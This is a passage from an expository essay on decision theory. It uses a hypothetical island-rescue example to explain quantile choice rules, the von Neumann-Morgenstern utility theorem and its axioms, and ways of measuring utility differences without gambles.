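The same feature means that a small change in probability can reverse her choice. She takes a 51% chance of D and a 49% chance of A over B for certain, because the running total at A is only 0.49 and the median is therefore D. If the chance of D falls to 49%, the median is A and she takes B. This change of two percentage points moves the gamble's value from the top of the list to the bottom, whereas under expected utility it would lower the value by only 2% of the difference in utility between A and D.

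A median chooser is indifferent to even large improvements that leave the median unchanged. Suppose a plan has a 49% chance of A and a 51% chance of B, which evacuates 70 people. Its median outcome is B. If we replace A with D, which evacuates everybody, the median is still B. She is therefore indifferent between the two plans, although the second stochastically dominates the first. Quantile choosers never prefer a dominated option, but they may be indifferent between it and a better one. Manski considers such ties too common to be reasonable.

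He repairs this by using a sequence of quantiles. If two options tie on the first quantile, the chooser compares the second, and so on. Plan S and plan H (an even chance of B or D) both have the lower median B, but H wins because its 0.75-quantile is higher. With a sequence rich enough to distinguish any two gambles, a dominating option always wins, and the rule is still ordinal. However, the later quantiles matter only after an exact tie. If one plan gives a 49% chance of A and a 51% chance of C, and another gives a 51% chance of B and a 49% chance of D, their medians are C and B, so someone who starts with the median chooses the first plan. She accepts a 49% risk of evacuating nobody because the first plan's median is 90 people evacuated and the second's is 70.

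Easwaran's 2026 paper on risk-weighted utility includes a rule that repairs maximin differently, by giving the worst outcome infinite weight. If two gambles have different worst outcomes, the one with the better worst outcome wins, so a ranking is enough to decide. If their worst outcomes are equal, the chooser compares the weighted steps above them, which requires knowing the sizes of those steps. For example, let R(p) = p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Compare a 90% chance of B with an 80% chance of D, where both plans otherwise yield A. If A is worth 0, B is worth b and D is worth 1, the weighted steps above A are worth 9b in the first plan and 4 in the second, so the first wins if b is greater than 4/9. It wins by 6.3 to 4 with headcounts, but loses by about 2.2 to 4 with fourth powers of headcounts. The rule therefore needs an interval measure to compare improvements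 above the worst outcome.

Gambles with more than one stage create another difficulty for quantile choosers. Manski notes that quantiles, unlike expectations, do not combine in a simple way across stages. Suppose the boats have a 90% chance of starting, and nobody gets off the island if they don't. Once the boats have started, a median chooser prefers a 51% chance of D, with A otherwise, to B for certain. Beforehand, the first plan has a 45.9% chance of D and a median of A, while the second has a 90% chance of B and a median of B, so she prefers the second. If she plans in advance, she will want to change her plan as soon as the boats start, although she has learned only that they started, which she had already allowed for and which affected both plans equally.

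### Comparing plans state by state

Someone might hope to do better by comparing plans directly and choosing the one more likely to turn out better. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be calm, windy or foggy, and three plans lead to outcomes that we rank from 1 (worst) to 3 (best):

| Plan | Calm | Wind | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X does better than Y in calm weather and in fog, so it is better with probability 2/3. Likewise, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, each with probability 2/3, so the rule ranks the plans in a cycle. All three plans have the same chance of every outcome, so anyone who looks only at the probabilities of outcomes is indifferent between them.

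Requiring a larger majority doesn't help. No rule for three equally likely states and four ranked outcomes can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The comparison of two plans depends only on which does better in each state.
- Equally likely states are interchangeable.
- The resulting preferences are complete and transitive.
- A plan that does better in every state is preferred.

To prove it, take all the pairs of plans in which one does better in two states and the other does better in the third. The first two conditions require us to treat all such pairs alike. X, Y and Z form a cycle if we always prefer the plan that does better in two states, and a cycle in the opposite direction if we always prefer the other plan. So we must treat every such pair as tied. Now consider a plan W that yields D in two states and A in the third. In two states W does better than a plan that yields B for certain,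 and in the third it does worse, so the two plans tie. For the same reason, W ties with a plan that yields C for certain. By transitivity, B for certain ties with C for certain, although C is better in every state.

Each of the rules above violates at least one of these conditions. The rule of choosing the plan more likely to be better violates transitivity, and a rule that considers only calm weather violates the equal treatment of states. Quantile choosers violate the first condition because they also compare outcomes across states. The proof uses no numerical probabilities, only the judgement that the states are equally likely, so it is also relevant to attempts to rank both outcomes and probabilities without measuring either. Rostek says this approach has become popular in artificial intelligence through the work of Boutilier, Dubois and others.

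Han considered a vote between quantiles instead of states, in which one gamble beats another if it has the better outcome at more than half of the quantile levels between 0 and 1. He found that this rule can also produce cycles. For example, suppose three gambles each have three equally likely outcomes. The first yields 3, 4 or 8, the second 2, 6 or 7, and the third 1, 5 or 9. The first beats the second at the bottom and top thirds of the levels, the second beats the third at the bottom and middle thirds, and the third beats the first at the middle and top thirds. Han also considered choosing by the median, which avoids cycles, but found it arbitrary to pick the median over other quantiles.

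### Where modest data are an advantage

Despite these drawbacks, quantile rules suit some problems better than expected utility does. Rostek's examples include careers, letter grades and online ratings, which people can often rank without being able to say how far apart they are. She also includes people who know their utilities but want a decision that doesn't depend on them, and advisers whose clients agree only that more is better.

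One of Manski's examples shows how little information a quantile chooser needs. A person can pay to draw several offers at once and then take the best. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and each draw costs 5. The median of the best of n offers is 100 × 0.5^(1/n). After costs, one draw leaves a median of 45, two leave 60.7, three leave 64.4 and four leave 64.1. A median chooser should therefore make three draws, whatever her utility for money, as long as she prefers more to less. An expected utility maximiser would need to know how quickly the value of extra money falls.

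Quantiles are also less sensitive to extreme outcomes. If very large gains or losses are not rare enough, a gamble's expected utility may not exist, but its quantiles at levels strictly between 0 and 1 always exist. Fadina and colleagues note that banks and insurers have long used a quantile of losses, called Value-at-Risk, as a standard measure of risk. Regulators have since proposed replacing it with Expected Shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the quantile and so takes their sizes into account.

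Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, apply the quantile rule to health policy, with shares of a population in place of probabilities. A planner looks at how well a policy serves each person and ranks policies by a chosen quantile of that distribution. Choosing a low quantile expresses strong aversion to inequality, and at the extreme the planner considers only the worst-off person, as Rawls proposed. Britain's National Health Service instead relies on average quality-adjusted life years. On this scale, a year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and surveys supply the values of the states between. Its users assume the scale is an interval measure, so that a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as one from 0.6 to 0.8.

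A planner who uses quantiles can drop that assumption but still has to compare different people. Manski and Mullahy do this by assigning everyone the value d for d years in full health followed by death. They place other prospects on this scale by asking people to choose between them and healthy years. If someone prefers ten years with a chronic illness to six healthy years, but would rather have seven healthy years, the ten years of illness have a value between 6 and 7 for that person. This method doesn't require the seventh healthy year to add as much as the first, but it assumes that seven healthy years are equally good for everyone, young or old, which no individual's ranking can establish.

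The advantage shows up when some people consider a condition worse than death. Suppose five people value ten years with it at 8.5, 7.5, 7.5, 5.5 and some negative number. The median is 7.5 whatever that number is, but the mean is 5.6 if it is −1 and 3.8 if it is −10. The standard survey lets people express only moderately negative values. Analysts commonly treat the lowest permitted answer as standing for a lower true value, and estimate the mean with a model that assumes a normal distribution. Manski and Mullahy criticise this because the estimates are sensitive to that assumption. However, the cut-off also limits their own method at low quantiles. If 20% of people give the lowest permitted answer, the median is unaffected, but if that answer stands for a lower true value, the 0.1-quantile could be anywhere at or below it. A planner who cares most about the worst off is therefore the most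 likely to lack the information she needs.

Manski and Mullahy argue that treating the average as the only reasonable standard is indefensible, and that anyone who prefers quantiles must decide which quantile to use. A planner who maximises the median, for example, is indifferent to any loss among the worst-off 40%, provided that the median stays the same. They acknowledge that the rule is essentially what social choice theorists call "positional dictatorship", because the person at one position in the distribution determines the result.

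### Leaving some choices open

A chooser who accepts that some choices have no single right answer doesn't need to pick a quantile. Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no available alternative stochastically dominates it. The service may then choose either S or G, but must reject both if H is available. This theory needs only a ranking, and it also applies to gambles whose expected value is infinite or undefined.

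On its own, the theory is too permissive. It allows someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save at least 10. Tarsney hopes to rule out such choices with background uncertainty. This is independent uncertainty about value elsewhere, and it can make one option dominate another.

In his example, a person can either do nothing or take a gamble that saves two lives with probability p, loses one life with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing. The gamble saves more lives in expectation than doing nothing if p is greater than 0.25. Without background uncertainty, it does not dominate doing nothing at any p up to 0.5. Now suppose the person is 95% confident that the value elsewhere lies within 500 lives of zero, and her uncertainty follows a particular bell-shaped distribution with fairly thick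 tails. The gamble then dominates if p exceeds about 0.2523.

To see why, let x be any total value. The gamble raises the total to x or more if it saves two lives and the background value was at most 2 below x. It lowers the total below x if it costs a life and the background value was less than 1 above x. Because the background is spread so widely, its probability of falling in a short interval is nearly proportional to the interval's length. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching every x if 2p is at least slightly more than 0.5 × 1.

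The lengths 2 and 1 are sizes of differences. Suppose the goal ranks the same three results in the same order, but saving two lives counts for only 1.2 times as much as losing one. The gamble then needs a p above roughly 0.42. We cannot tell from a ranking of the three results which figure is right. Tarsney acknowledges this and describes the result as near-agreement with expected value on one "privileged" assignment of values, the one on which the values of the option and the background can be added together. Even with that assignment, the agreement weakens when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He counts this in the theory's favour because it allows people to decline such gambles.

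He imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, to show that background uncertainty can matter to a rational person. Methuselah can have either 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems permissible. But suppose a box will also add a random number of happy or unhappy years, possibly many thousands, to either option. The gamble then gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 years, so Methuselah no longer has a reason to choose the safe option.

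This argument is convincing for Methuselah because the years from the box and from his choice add up to a total, and he needs only to prefer a higher total. It carries over to a rescue service that cares only about how many people it saves across all its operations, but not to one that believes saving people elsewhere cannot make up for leaving someone on this island.

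## How can choices between gambles supply a unit?

The rescue service still lacks b, the position of B on a scale from A to D. It can find b by asking how good the odds of evacuating everybody would have to be before it gave up evacuating 70 for certain. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty contain this kind of information, while choices between certain outcomes do not. The mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944 with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. An appendix to their 1947 edition connected the expected utility formula with a ranking of gambles. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, describes theirs as a novel version of the theory, based on preferences. They worked out the values of outcomes from preferences between gambles, whereas Bernoulli had started with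 the values and worked out which gambles to take.

### Building the scale

Let A have the value 0 and D the value 1. Now compare B for certain with a gamble that yields D with probability p and A otherwise. Suppose the service prefers B when p is 0.5 or 0.7, prefers the gamble when p is 0.8 or 0.9, and finds the two equally good when p is 0.75. If it ranks gambles by expected utility, B must have the same value as that last gamble:

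u(B) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The step from A to B is therefore three times as large as the step from B to D, and plan S beats plan G by 0.75 to 0.5. In the same way, if getting C for certain is as good as a 90% chance of D and a 10% chance of A, then C has the value 0.9.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* extends the method to outcomes better than D or worse than A, the two fixed points. Suppose the service would most like to evacuate everybody and their animals. We look for a gamble between this outcome and A that is as good as D for certain. If the chance of the better outcome has to be 80%, its value x satisfies 0.8x = 1, so x is 1.25. For an outcome worse than A, such as losing a boat's crew as well, we look for a gamble between it and D that is as good as A for certain. If that takes a 20% chance of D, then 0.2 + 0.8x = 0, so x is −0.25.

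So far the service's answers about B and C could not have conflicted, because any two chances in the right order give two values in the right order. We can test the values by asking the service what probability q would make C for certain exactly as good as a gamble that yields D with probability q and B otherwise. If the values are right, q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.9, so q = 0.6. If the service instead requires a 75% chance of D, no set of values can explain all three answers by expected utility.

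Someone who follows Buchak's rule with R(p) = p² would give such answers. She values a 75% chance of D at 0.75² = 0.5625, so B has the value 0.5625 for her, and C has the value 0.81. In the third comparison, she is indifferent when 0.5625 + 0.4375q² = 0.81, which makes q about 0.75. Her first two answers match the service's, but the third shows that she doesn't maximise expected utility.

The method uses the expected utility formula to obtain numerical values, which may look circular because ordinalists objected that the formula makes no sense without them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that we are applying the formula backwards, from choices to values, and that measuring anything we cannot observe directly requires an assumption about how it relates to things we can observe. The reply is a good one because the third question could have shown the assumption to be false. The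 method also assumes that the service believes the stated probabilities. If it thinks a "75% chance" is really 60%, its answer implies a value of 0.6 for B.

### What each axiom contributes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not simply assume that people maximise expected utility. They derived the formula from conditions on preferences, usually called axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, the conditions for a ranking, which must now hold for gambles as well as outcomes. The other two are new (X, Y and Z may be outcomes or gambles):

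- *Continuity*: if a person ranks Y between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence*: she ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when she ranks "X with probability p, otherwise Z" at least as high as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for every Z and every p above 0.

Completeness ensures that every question we ask the service has an answer, and transitivity ensures that the answers form a ranking. Because the questions are about gambles, the answers contain more information than a ranking of the outcomes. Continuity ensures that the search for the right odds succeeds, so B gets a number. Independence ensures that a higher chance of D is always better, so B gets only one number. Independence also lets us replace any outcome in a gamble with something equally good.

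The expected utility formula follows from such replacements. Suppose a plan yields B with probability 0.5, C with 0.3 and A with 0.2. The service considers B as good as a 75% chance of D and C as good as a 90% chance of D, with A otherwise in both cases. If we put these gambles in place of B and C, the plan becomes a gamble between D and A alone, and its overall chance of D is

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.645

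This is also the plan's expected utility. We can convert every plan this way into an equally good gamble between D and A, and the service prefers the plan whose gamble has the higher chance of D. The calculation also requires that people judge a gamble with several stages only by the overall chances of its outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this condition as a fifth axiom, called Reduction, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a technical assumption.

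Many people's choices violate independence. The encyclopedia gives a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais (1953). Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If winning nothing has the value 0, $2,500 has the value 1 and $2,400 has the value v, the first preference requires v to be greater than 0.33 + 0.66v, so v must exceed 33/34, or about 0.97. The second requires 0.33 to be greater than 0.34v, so v must be less than 33/34.

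The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, which by independence should not change which option a person prefers. People commonly explain their choices by saying that the first pair offers a good prize for certain, whereas either option in the second could leave them with nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether these preferences are irrational, but no single value for $2,400 fits them all under expected utility.

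### Existence and uniqueness

The first of the theorem's two parts concerns existence. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that she ranks gamble P at least as high as gamble Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies the axioms. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) formalises this result in both directions.

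The uniqueness part of the theorem supplies the unit. It is the earlier result that two functions which both represent the same preferences by expected utility can differ only in their unit and zero. So once the service has chosen numbers for A and D, its preferences determine all the other numbers. Existence alone would not distinguish the new measure from an ordinal one, which also exists but does not measure the sizes of steps.

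The theorem requires preferences over a very large set of gambles, including every mixture of gambles in the set. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Patrick Suppes considered this unrealistic. He preferred to work with a finite set of outcomes and only some of the possible comparisons, although this made his theorems less general.

The unit also applies to only one chooser. Suppose a second rescue service ranks every gamble as the first does. Both then have the values 0, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, but the difference between A and D may matter enormously to one service and only slightly to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people choosing holidays, one of whom loves the best destination while the other finds it only the least bad option. We therefore cannot add one chooser's utilities to another's without further assumptions.

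### The cardinal utility which is ordinal

The theorem puzzled economists who had learned to do without numerical utility. Some thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had restored the measurable utility of the nineteenth century. Others thought the two had found a new kind of cardinal utility, and a third group thought their utility was really ordinal. William Baumol wrote in 1958 of "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". In a passage quoted by Econlib, he set out to show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's index was just an ordinal measure in the neoclassical sense.

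The phrase sounds like a contradiction, but there is something to it. The axioms concern only a ranking of gambles. Any increasing function of expected utility represents that ranking equally well, so we may, for instance, square the expected utility of every gamble, provided that none is negative. This is different from squaring the values of the outcomes before taking the average, which can reverse choices:

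| Plan | Expected utility | Square of expected utility | Expected utility after squaring the outcomes' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: even chance of B or D | 0.875 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| S: B for certain | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 70% chance of D, otherwise A | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

The first two columns of figures rank the plans in the same order. In the last column, the 70% chance of D moves above plan S.

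Baccelli and Mongin resolve the puzzle by distinguishing two senses of "cardinal". A measure is *absolutely cardinal* if it is unique up to a change of unit and zero, and *relatively cardinal* if this holds only for a given form of representation, such as the expected utility formula. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is relatively cardinal. If it were absolutely cardinal, the expected utilities of gambles would also be unique up to a change of unit and zero, so we could not replace them with their squares.

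They conclude that both sides of the debate made mistakes. Some economists who called the measure cardinal took it to be absolutely cardinal, while those who called it ordinal overlooked how much the expected utility formula restricts it. The formula requires B to have a value of 0.75, whereas an ordinal measure would allow any value between 0 and 1.

We can see what this means for the unit by using the squared figures as the basic measure. B then has the value 0.5625. To value a gamble, we take the square root of each outcome's value, average the roots using the probabilities, and square the result. This rule leads to exactly the same choices as expected utility, but the step from A to B is now only about 1.3 times as large as the step from B to D, instead of three times. The preferences fit both descriptions. The service can use either measure to choose a plan if it keeps to the rule that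 goes with it, but it cannot cite its choices alone as proof that the first step is three times as large. (The same qualification applies to units found without gambles, and whether the 3:1 ratio describes attainment of the goal is a further question.)

### When no odds are good enough

Suppose the service regards leaving everybody behind (A) as so terrible that it would never risk A if it could have B for certain. It still prefers D to B, but it prefers B to every gamble between D and A, even one with a 99.9999% chance of D. No number for B can represent these preferences by expected utility. A gamble with probability p of D is worth p, so B would have to be worth more than every p below 1, and therefore at least 1. But D is worth 1 and is better than B, so B would also have to be worth less than 1.

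Continuity fails here because there is no chance of D at which the service is indifferent. A very cautious service can still satisfy continuity. If it would accept the gamble only once the probability of A fell to one in a billion, B would have a value very close to 1.

Where continuity fails, we can use two numbers instead of one. The first records whether the service has avoided A, and is 0 for A and 1 for B, C and D. The second measures the remaining differences, and is 0 for B, 0.6 for C and 1 for D. A's second number can be anything, so we set it to 0. We rank gambles by the expected value of the first number, and use the expected value of the second only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order. Plan S has expected values (1, 0), and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of D and a 0.1% chance of A has (0.999, 0.999), so plan S ranks higher. If two plans carry the same 1% risk of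 A, we compare their second expected values. A 99% chance of C has 0.594, so it ranks above a 50% chance of D with a 49% chance of B, which has 0.5.

*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* credits Hausner and Thrall with beginning the study of such measures. ("Non-Archimedean" means that small gains need not add up to a large one, however many there are.) *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives lists of expected utilities, compared in this order, directly from a person's preferences. The service still has a unit for the differences between B, C and D, because it is willing to gamble among those three, but it has no rate at which gains in the second number could make up for a loss in the first.

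Such preferences are hard to live by. The second number matters only when two plans carry exactly the same risk of A, which would rarely happen. A service that followed this order would give up the last 30 people to reduce the risk of A by one part in a billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10. Yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. This suggests that fewer people violate continuity than their answers imply, though it doesn't show that violating it is irrational.

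A forum post, *VNM expected utility theory*, offers a way to keep the single measure. It treats indifference as relative to context, meaning only that a person does not care enough about a difference to give up any chance of more important things. While A is possible, the service would count as indifferent between B, C and D. Once A is ruled out, its preferences among the other three would yield a measure with its own unit. This works for large decisions but leaves ties that the second number is meant to break.

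### When the service cannot say

The service may also be unable to find the point of indifference because it has no settled view. Suppose it prefers B for certain to any chance of D up to 60%, prefers any chance of 90% or more to B, and cannot compare B with the chances in between. This differs from indifference, because if the service were indifferent between B and an 80% chance of D, it would prefer an 81% chance to B. Here it cannot compare B with either chance.

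Whether this violates completeness depends on what preferences are. If they are choices, the service will always have a preference, because it must do something. If they are judgments about what is better, the service may have no judgment in this case, and many philosophers don't consider that irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without violating the other conditions of rationality.

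Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume a person can rank every pair of gambles. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent such incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. A person ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. They prove, under a technical condition on the possible outcomes, that such a set of functions exists whenever the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, and that it is unique in a well-defined sense.

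The service's set contains measures that value B anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. Plan G is worth 0.5, so plan S scores higher on all of them, and the service can choose S without narrowing the set. Plan S scores higher than an 80% chance of D on some measures and lower on others, so the service has no preference between them. If the set contained every measure that fits the ranking of outcomes, the service could choose between gambles only when one stochastically dominated the other. Each comparison the service can make between gambles removes some measures from the set, and once it can compare every pair, only one measure remains, apart from the choice of unit and zero.

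### Ramsey's method without given probabilities

All of these constructions take the probabilities as given, but the service has no reliable probability for the weather. If it refuses a plan that depends on the fog lifting, an observer cannot tell whether it doubts that the fog will lift or cares little about the last 30 people. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls this the problem of determining belief and desire at the same time. Ramsey's solution starts from an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. If she is indifferent between "D if the event happens, otherwise A" and "A if the event happens, otherwise D", she must consider the event as likely as not. It can then replace the coin flip. If she prefers B for certain to "D if the event happens, otherwise A", the step from A to B is larger for her than the step from B to D. With enough outcomes, she can find one halfway between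 A and D, then others halfway along each half, and so build a scale as fine as she needs. An observer can then use the scale to work out her other probabilities. If B has the value 0.75 and she finds it as good as "D if the fog lifts, otherwise A", she believes that the fog has a 75% chance of lifting.

Finding a suitable event proved difficult. Baccelli and Mongin recount an experiment by Davidson, Suppes and Siegel (1957), whose subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, or odd numbers to even ones, when betting on a coin or a die. The experimenters eventually used a die with a nonsense syllable on each face, either ZEJ or ZOJ, and their subjects showed no preference between the two. They then used gains and losses of a few cents to measure differences in utility, and derived utility functions where they could. The results were inconclusive as a test of expected utility theory. Baccelli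 and Mongin accept that experimenters can find such an event in practice, but point out that a person could have a well-defined ranking of gambles and never be indifferent to a swap of this kind, in which case Ramsey's method could not be applied.

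## Can a unit be established without gambles?

The rescue service might prefer not to answer questions about odds, and its answers may reflect its attitude to risk as well as how much each step does for its goal. We could instead ask which step does more for its goal, going from nobody evacuated to 70 people or from 70 to all 100.

Economists had this idea well before von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In his *Manual* of 1909, Pareto remarked that a consumer can know whether moving from one basket of goods to a second satisfies him more than moving from a third to a fourth, but he considered such comparisons too imprecise for science. Baccelli and Mongin recount how Oskar Lange revived them in 1934, claiming that someone who ranks moves between baskets as well as the baskets themselves has a cardinal utility function. Caldini (2020), in *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected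 and separable topological space*, states Lange's result as one about uniqueness. If a smooth function represents both rankings, any other function that does so differs from it only in unit and zero. The result doesn't show that such a function exists, and Lange's proof was faulty. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt gave seven axioms that guarantee its existence.

### Building a ruler

Let xy stand for the step from outcome x to outcome y. We write xy ≿ zw when the first step does at least as much for the goal as the second, xy ≻ zw when it does more, and xy ~ zw when they do equally much. Steps have a direction, so BA is a loss and ranks below AB. We want a function u such that

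xy ≿ zw exactly when u(y) − u(x) ≥ u(w) − u(z)

Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, gave simpler and more general conditions for this than earlier work, and derived the older results from them. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, sets out a slightly simplified version, which in our notation requires:

- *Weak order*: the ranking of steps is complete and transitive.
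- *Neutrality*: staying put counts the same everywhere, so xx ~ yy.
- *Concatenation*: if xy ≿ x′y′ and yz ≿ y′z′, then xz ≿ x′z′. Joining larger steps end to end gives a larger step.
- *Separability*: if xy ≿ xz, then wy ≿ wz. Which of two destinations is better doesn't depend on the starting point.
- *Archimedean condition*: no infinite series of equal steps, all upwards or all downwards, fits between two outcomes.
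- *Solvability*: if xy ≻ st ≻ xz, then there is an outcome w for which xw ~ st, and the same holds for steps that end at x.

If solvability holds, a suitable u exists exactly when the other five conditions hold. It is unique apart from its unit and zero.

Solvability lets us measure with a standard sequence, a series of outcomes in which every step to the next is equally large. Suppose the service could evacuate any number of people from 0 to 100, and we take the step from 0 to 25 as the unit. We ask how many people it would have to evacuate for the step up from 25 to be just as large an improvement, and it answers 48. We repeat the question from 48 and get 70, then 86 and 100.

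| People evacuated | 0 (A) | 25 | 48 | 70 (B) | 86 | 100 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Value if u(A) = 0 and u(D) = 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Three steps lead from A to B and two from B to D, so b is 0.6. C, with 90 people evacuated, falls between the marks at 86 and 100, so we need smaller steps. If the service places 93 halfway between 86 and 100, and 90 halfway between 86 and 93, then C lies 4.25 steps from A and has the value 0.85. We chose the first step so that marks would fall on B and D. Otherwise, we would halve the steps until the remaining error no longer mattered.

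These answers can conflict, so we can test them. By concatenation, the step from 0 to 48 must be as large as the step from 48 to 86, since each consists of two equal steps. If the service ranks the second step as larger, no values fit all its answers.

The Archimedean condition rules out steps so small that no number of them adds up to a larger step. Suppose the service can drop blankets on the island without evacuating anybody. If each blanket adds as much as the last, but no number of blankets is as good as evacuating 70 people, then infinitely many equal steps fit between A and B, and the distance from A to B can't be measured in blankets.

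Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, relied on an axiom, one of eleven, that requires a midpoint between any two outcomes. They defended it by citing psychologists' experiments in which people pick the tone halfway between two others. However, they compared the sizes of steps without regard to direction, so the step from A to B always equals the step from B to A. Baccelli and Mongin call this absurd for preferences, since it makes a person indifferent between going up and going down. Later axiom systems, including Köbberling's, keep the direction.

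### Short lists and steps that do not add up

People come in whole numbers, so the service cannot find an outcome halfway between 90 and 91 evacuated. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, notes that solvability in effect requires infinitely many outcomes, unless neighbouring outcomes are all equally far apart. With only A, B, C and D on the list, the service might say that AB is larger than BD. This puts b above 1/2 but doesn't tell us whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. (The ranking of outcomes alone settles a few comparisons of steps, such as that AD is larger than AB, but not this one.)

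Gerasimou gives two rankings of steps that no values can represent. In the first, the service considers CD larger than BC and BC larger than AB, but also considers AC larger than BD. This violates concatenation. In the second, the order from largest to smallest is

AD, AC, BD, BC, CD, AB

Here CD is larger than AB. Since AC consists of AB and BC, and BD consists of BC and CD, BD should be larger than AC, but the service ranks AC above BD. This ranking still satisfies concatenation as stated above, so with a list this short, the other axioms can hold even though no suitable u exists. Analysts can rule out such cases with a stronger condition called cancellation, which covers chains of comparisons of any length. Gerasimou objects that nobody can say in simple terms what cancellation requires of a person.

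He considers both rankings reasonable. His own model assigns each step a number and requires only that a larger step get a larger number, and that AC be at least as large as either AB or BC. The number for AC need not be the sum of the other two, so the model provides no unit. The economist Paul Samuelson had raised a similar doubt in 1938, when he found "absolutely no a priori reason" for preferences to satisfy concatenation.

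Whether Samuelson was right depends on what we ask the service. If we ask how strongly it feels about each change, its feelings about a long step need not be the sum of its feelings about the parts. If we ask how much each change does for the goal, AC and BD share the step BC, so they can differ only through AB and CD. A service that considers CD larger than AB but ranks AC above BD contradicts itself. A goal measure describes how much each change does for the goal, so concatenation is reasonable for it.

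Gerasimou also finds it unrealistic that someone's preference for one thing over another should be exactly r times as strong as their preference for a third over a fourth. The ruler doesn't require such a judgment. The service only judged steps to be equal, and we found that AB was 1.5 times as large as BD by counting them. A more serious practical problem is that errors accumulate. If the service once gives 46 instead of 48, every later mark moves too.

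### Can choices reveal the size of a step?

The economist R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that the assumption behind Lange's argument "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". He thought only introspection, or asking others about theirs, could support it. This was a serious objection for ordinalists because they relied on choices, such as tea over coffee, that reveal only a ranking.

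Suppes and Winet replied with a different kind of choice. An experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer. She may then trade the toaster for a waffle iron, or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she trades the toaster, the step from toaster to waffle iron is presumably at least as large for her as the step from waxer to blender. The experimenter can compare every step with every other by making a series of such offers. Six appliances are too few to satisfy the axioms, but a longer list would come closer to satisfying them.

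In another version, she says how much she would pay for each exchange, and the larger step is the one she would pay more for. Her utility for money need not be proportional to the amount. Hours of labour can also be used instead of money. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the method brings in something from outside the original list of outcomes. It therefore requires further assumptions, for instance that she always prefers more money to less, whichever appliances she has, and that some amount of money exactly makes up for each exchange.

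When the housewife trades appliances, she is choosing between pairs, because she ends up with either a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender. If she needs a blender to make waffle batter, a waffle iron is worth less to her with a waxer than with a blender, so her choice does not show the size of a single step. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that the method requires each appliance to have the same value whatever else she owns, and they suggest testing this by experiment.

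Exchanges for the worse are another problem, because people don't make them willingly. An experimenter can force a subject to give up one thing or another, but Allen might not have counted this as a choice. Baccelli and Mongin reply that standard experiments on gambles also give people orders in artificial situations. Forced exchanges may also be unnecessary. The axioms imply that if one improvement is larger than another, reversing it is the larger loss, so we can infer comparisons of losses from comparisons of gains.

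Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choices between exchanges can reveal differences in preference. Their argument refutes Allen's claim that no act of choice could do so, but it doesn't show that anyone has made the measurement successfully. When Luce and Suppes reviewed the subject in 1965, they knew of no experiments that had tried either the payment or the exchange method. Suppes was less worried about introspection than Allen was. He and Winet thought some fields, such as the study of welfare, could properly rely on it. The service can also ask itself which step matters more, because it wants to measure its own goal and doesn't need to convince an observer.

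### Trading one component of a goal for another

Many goals have several components. For these goals, a ranking can supply a unit without any comparison of steps. Suppose the service must also evacuate a second island, where 60 people live in less danger. An outcome is now a pair such as (25, 30), meaning 25 people evacuated from the first island and 30 from the second. The service only ranks these pairs.

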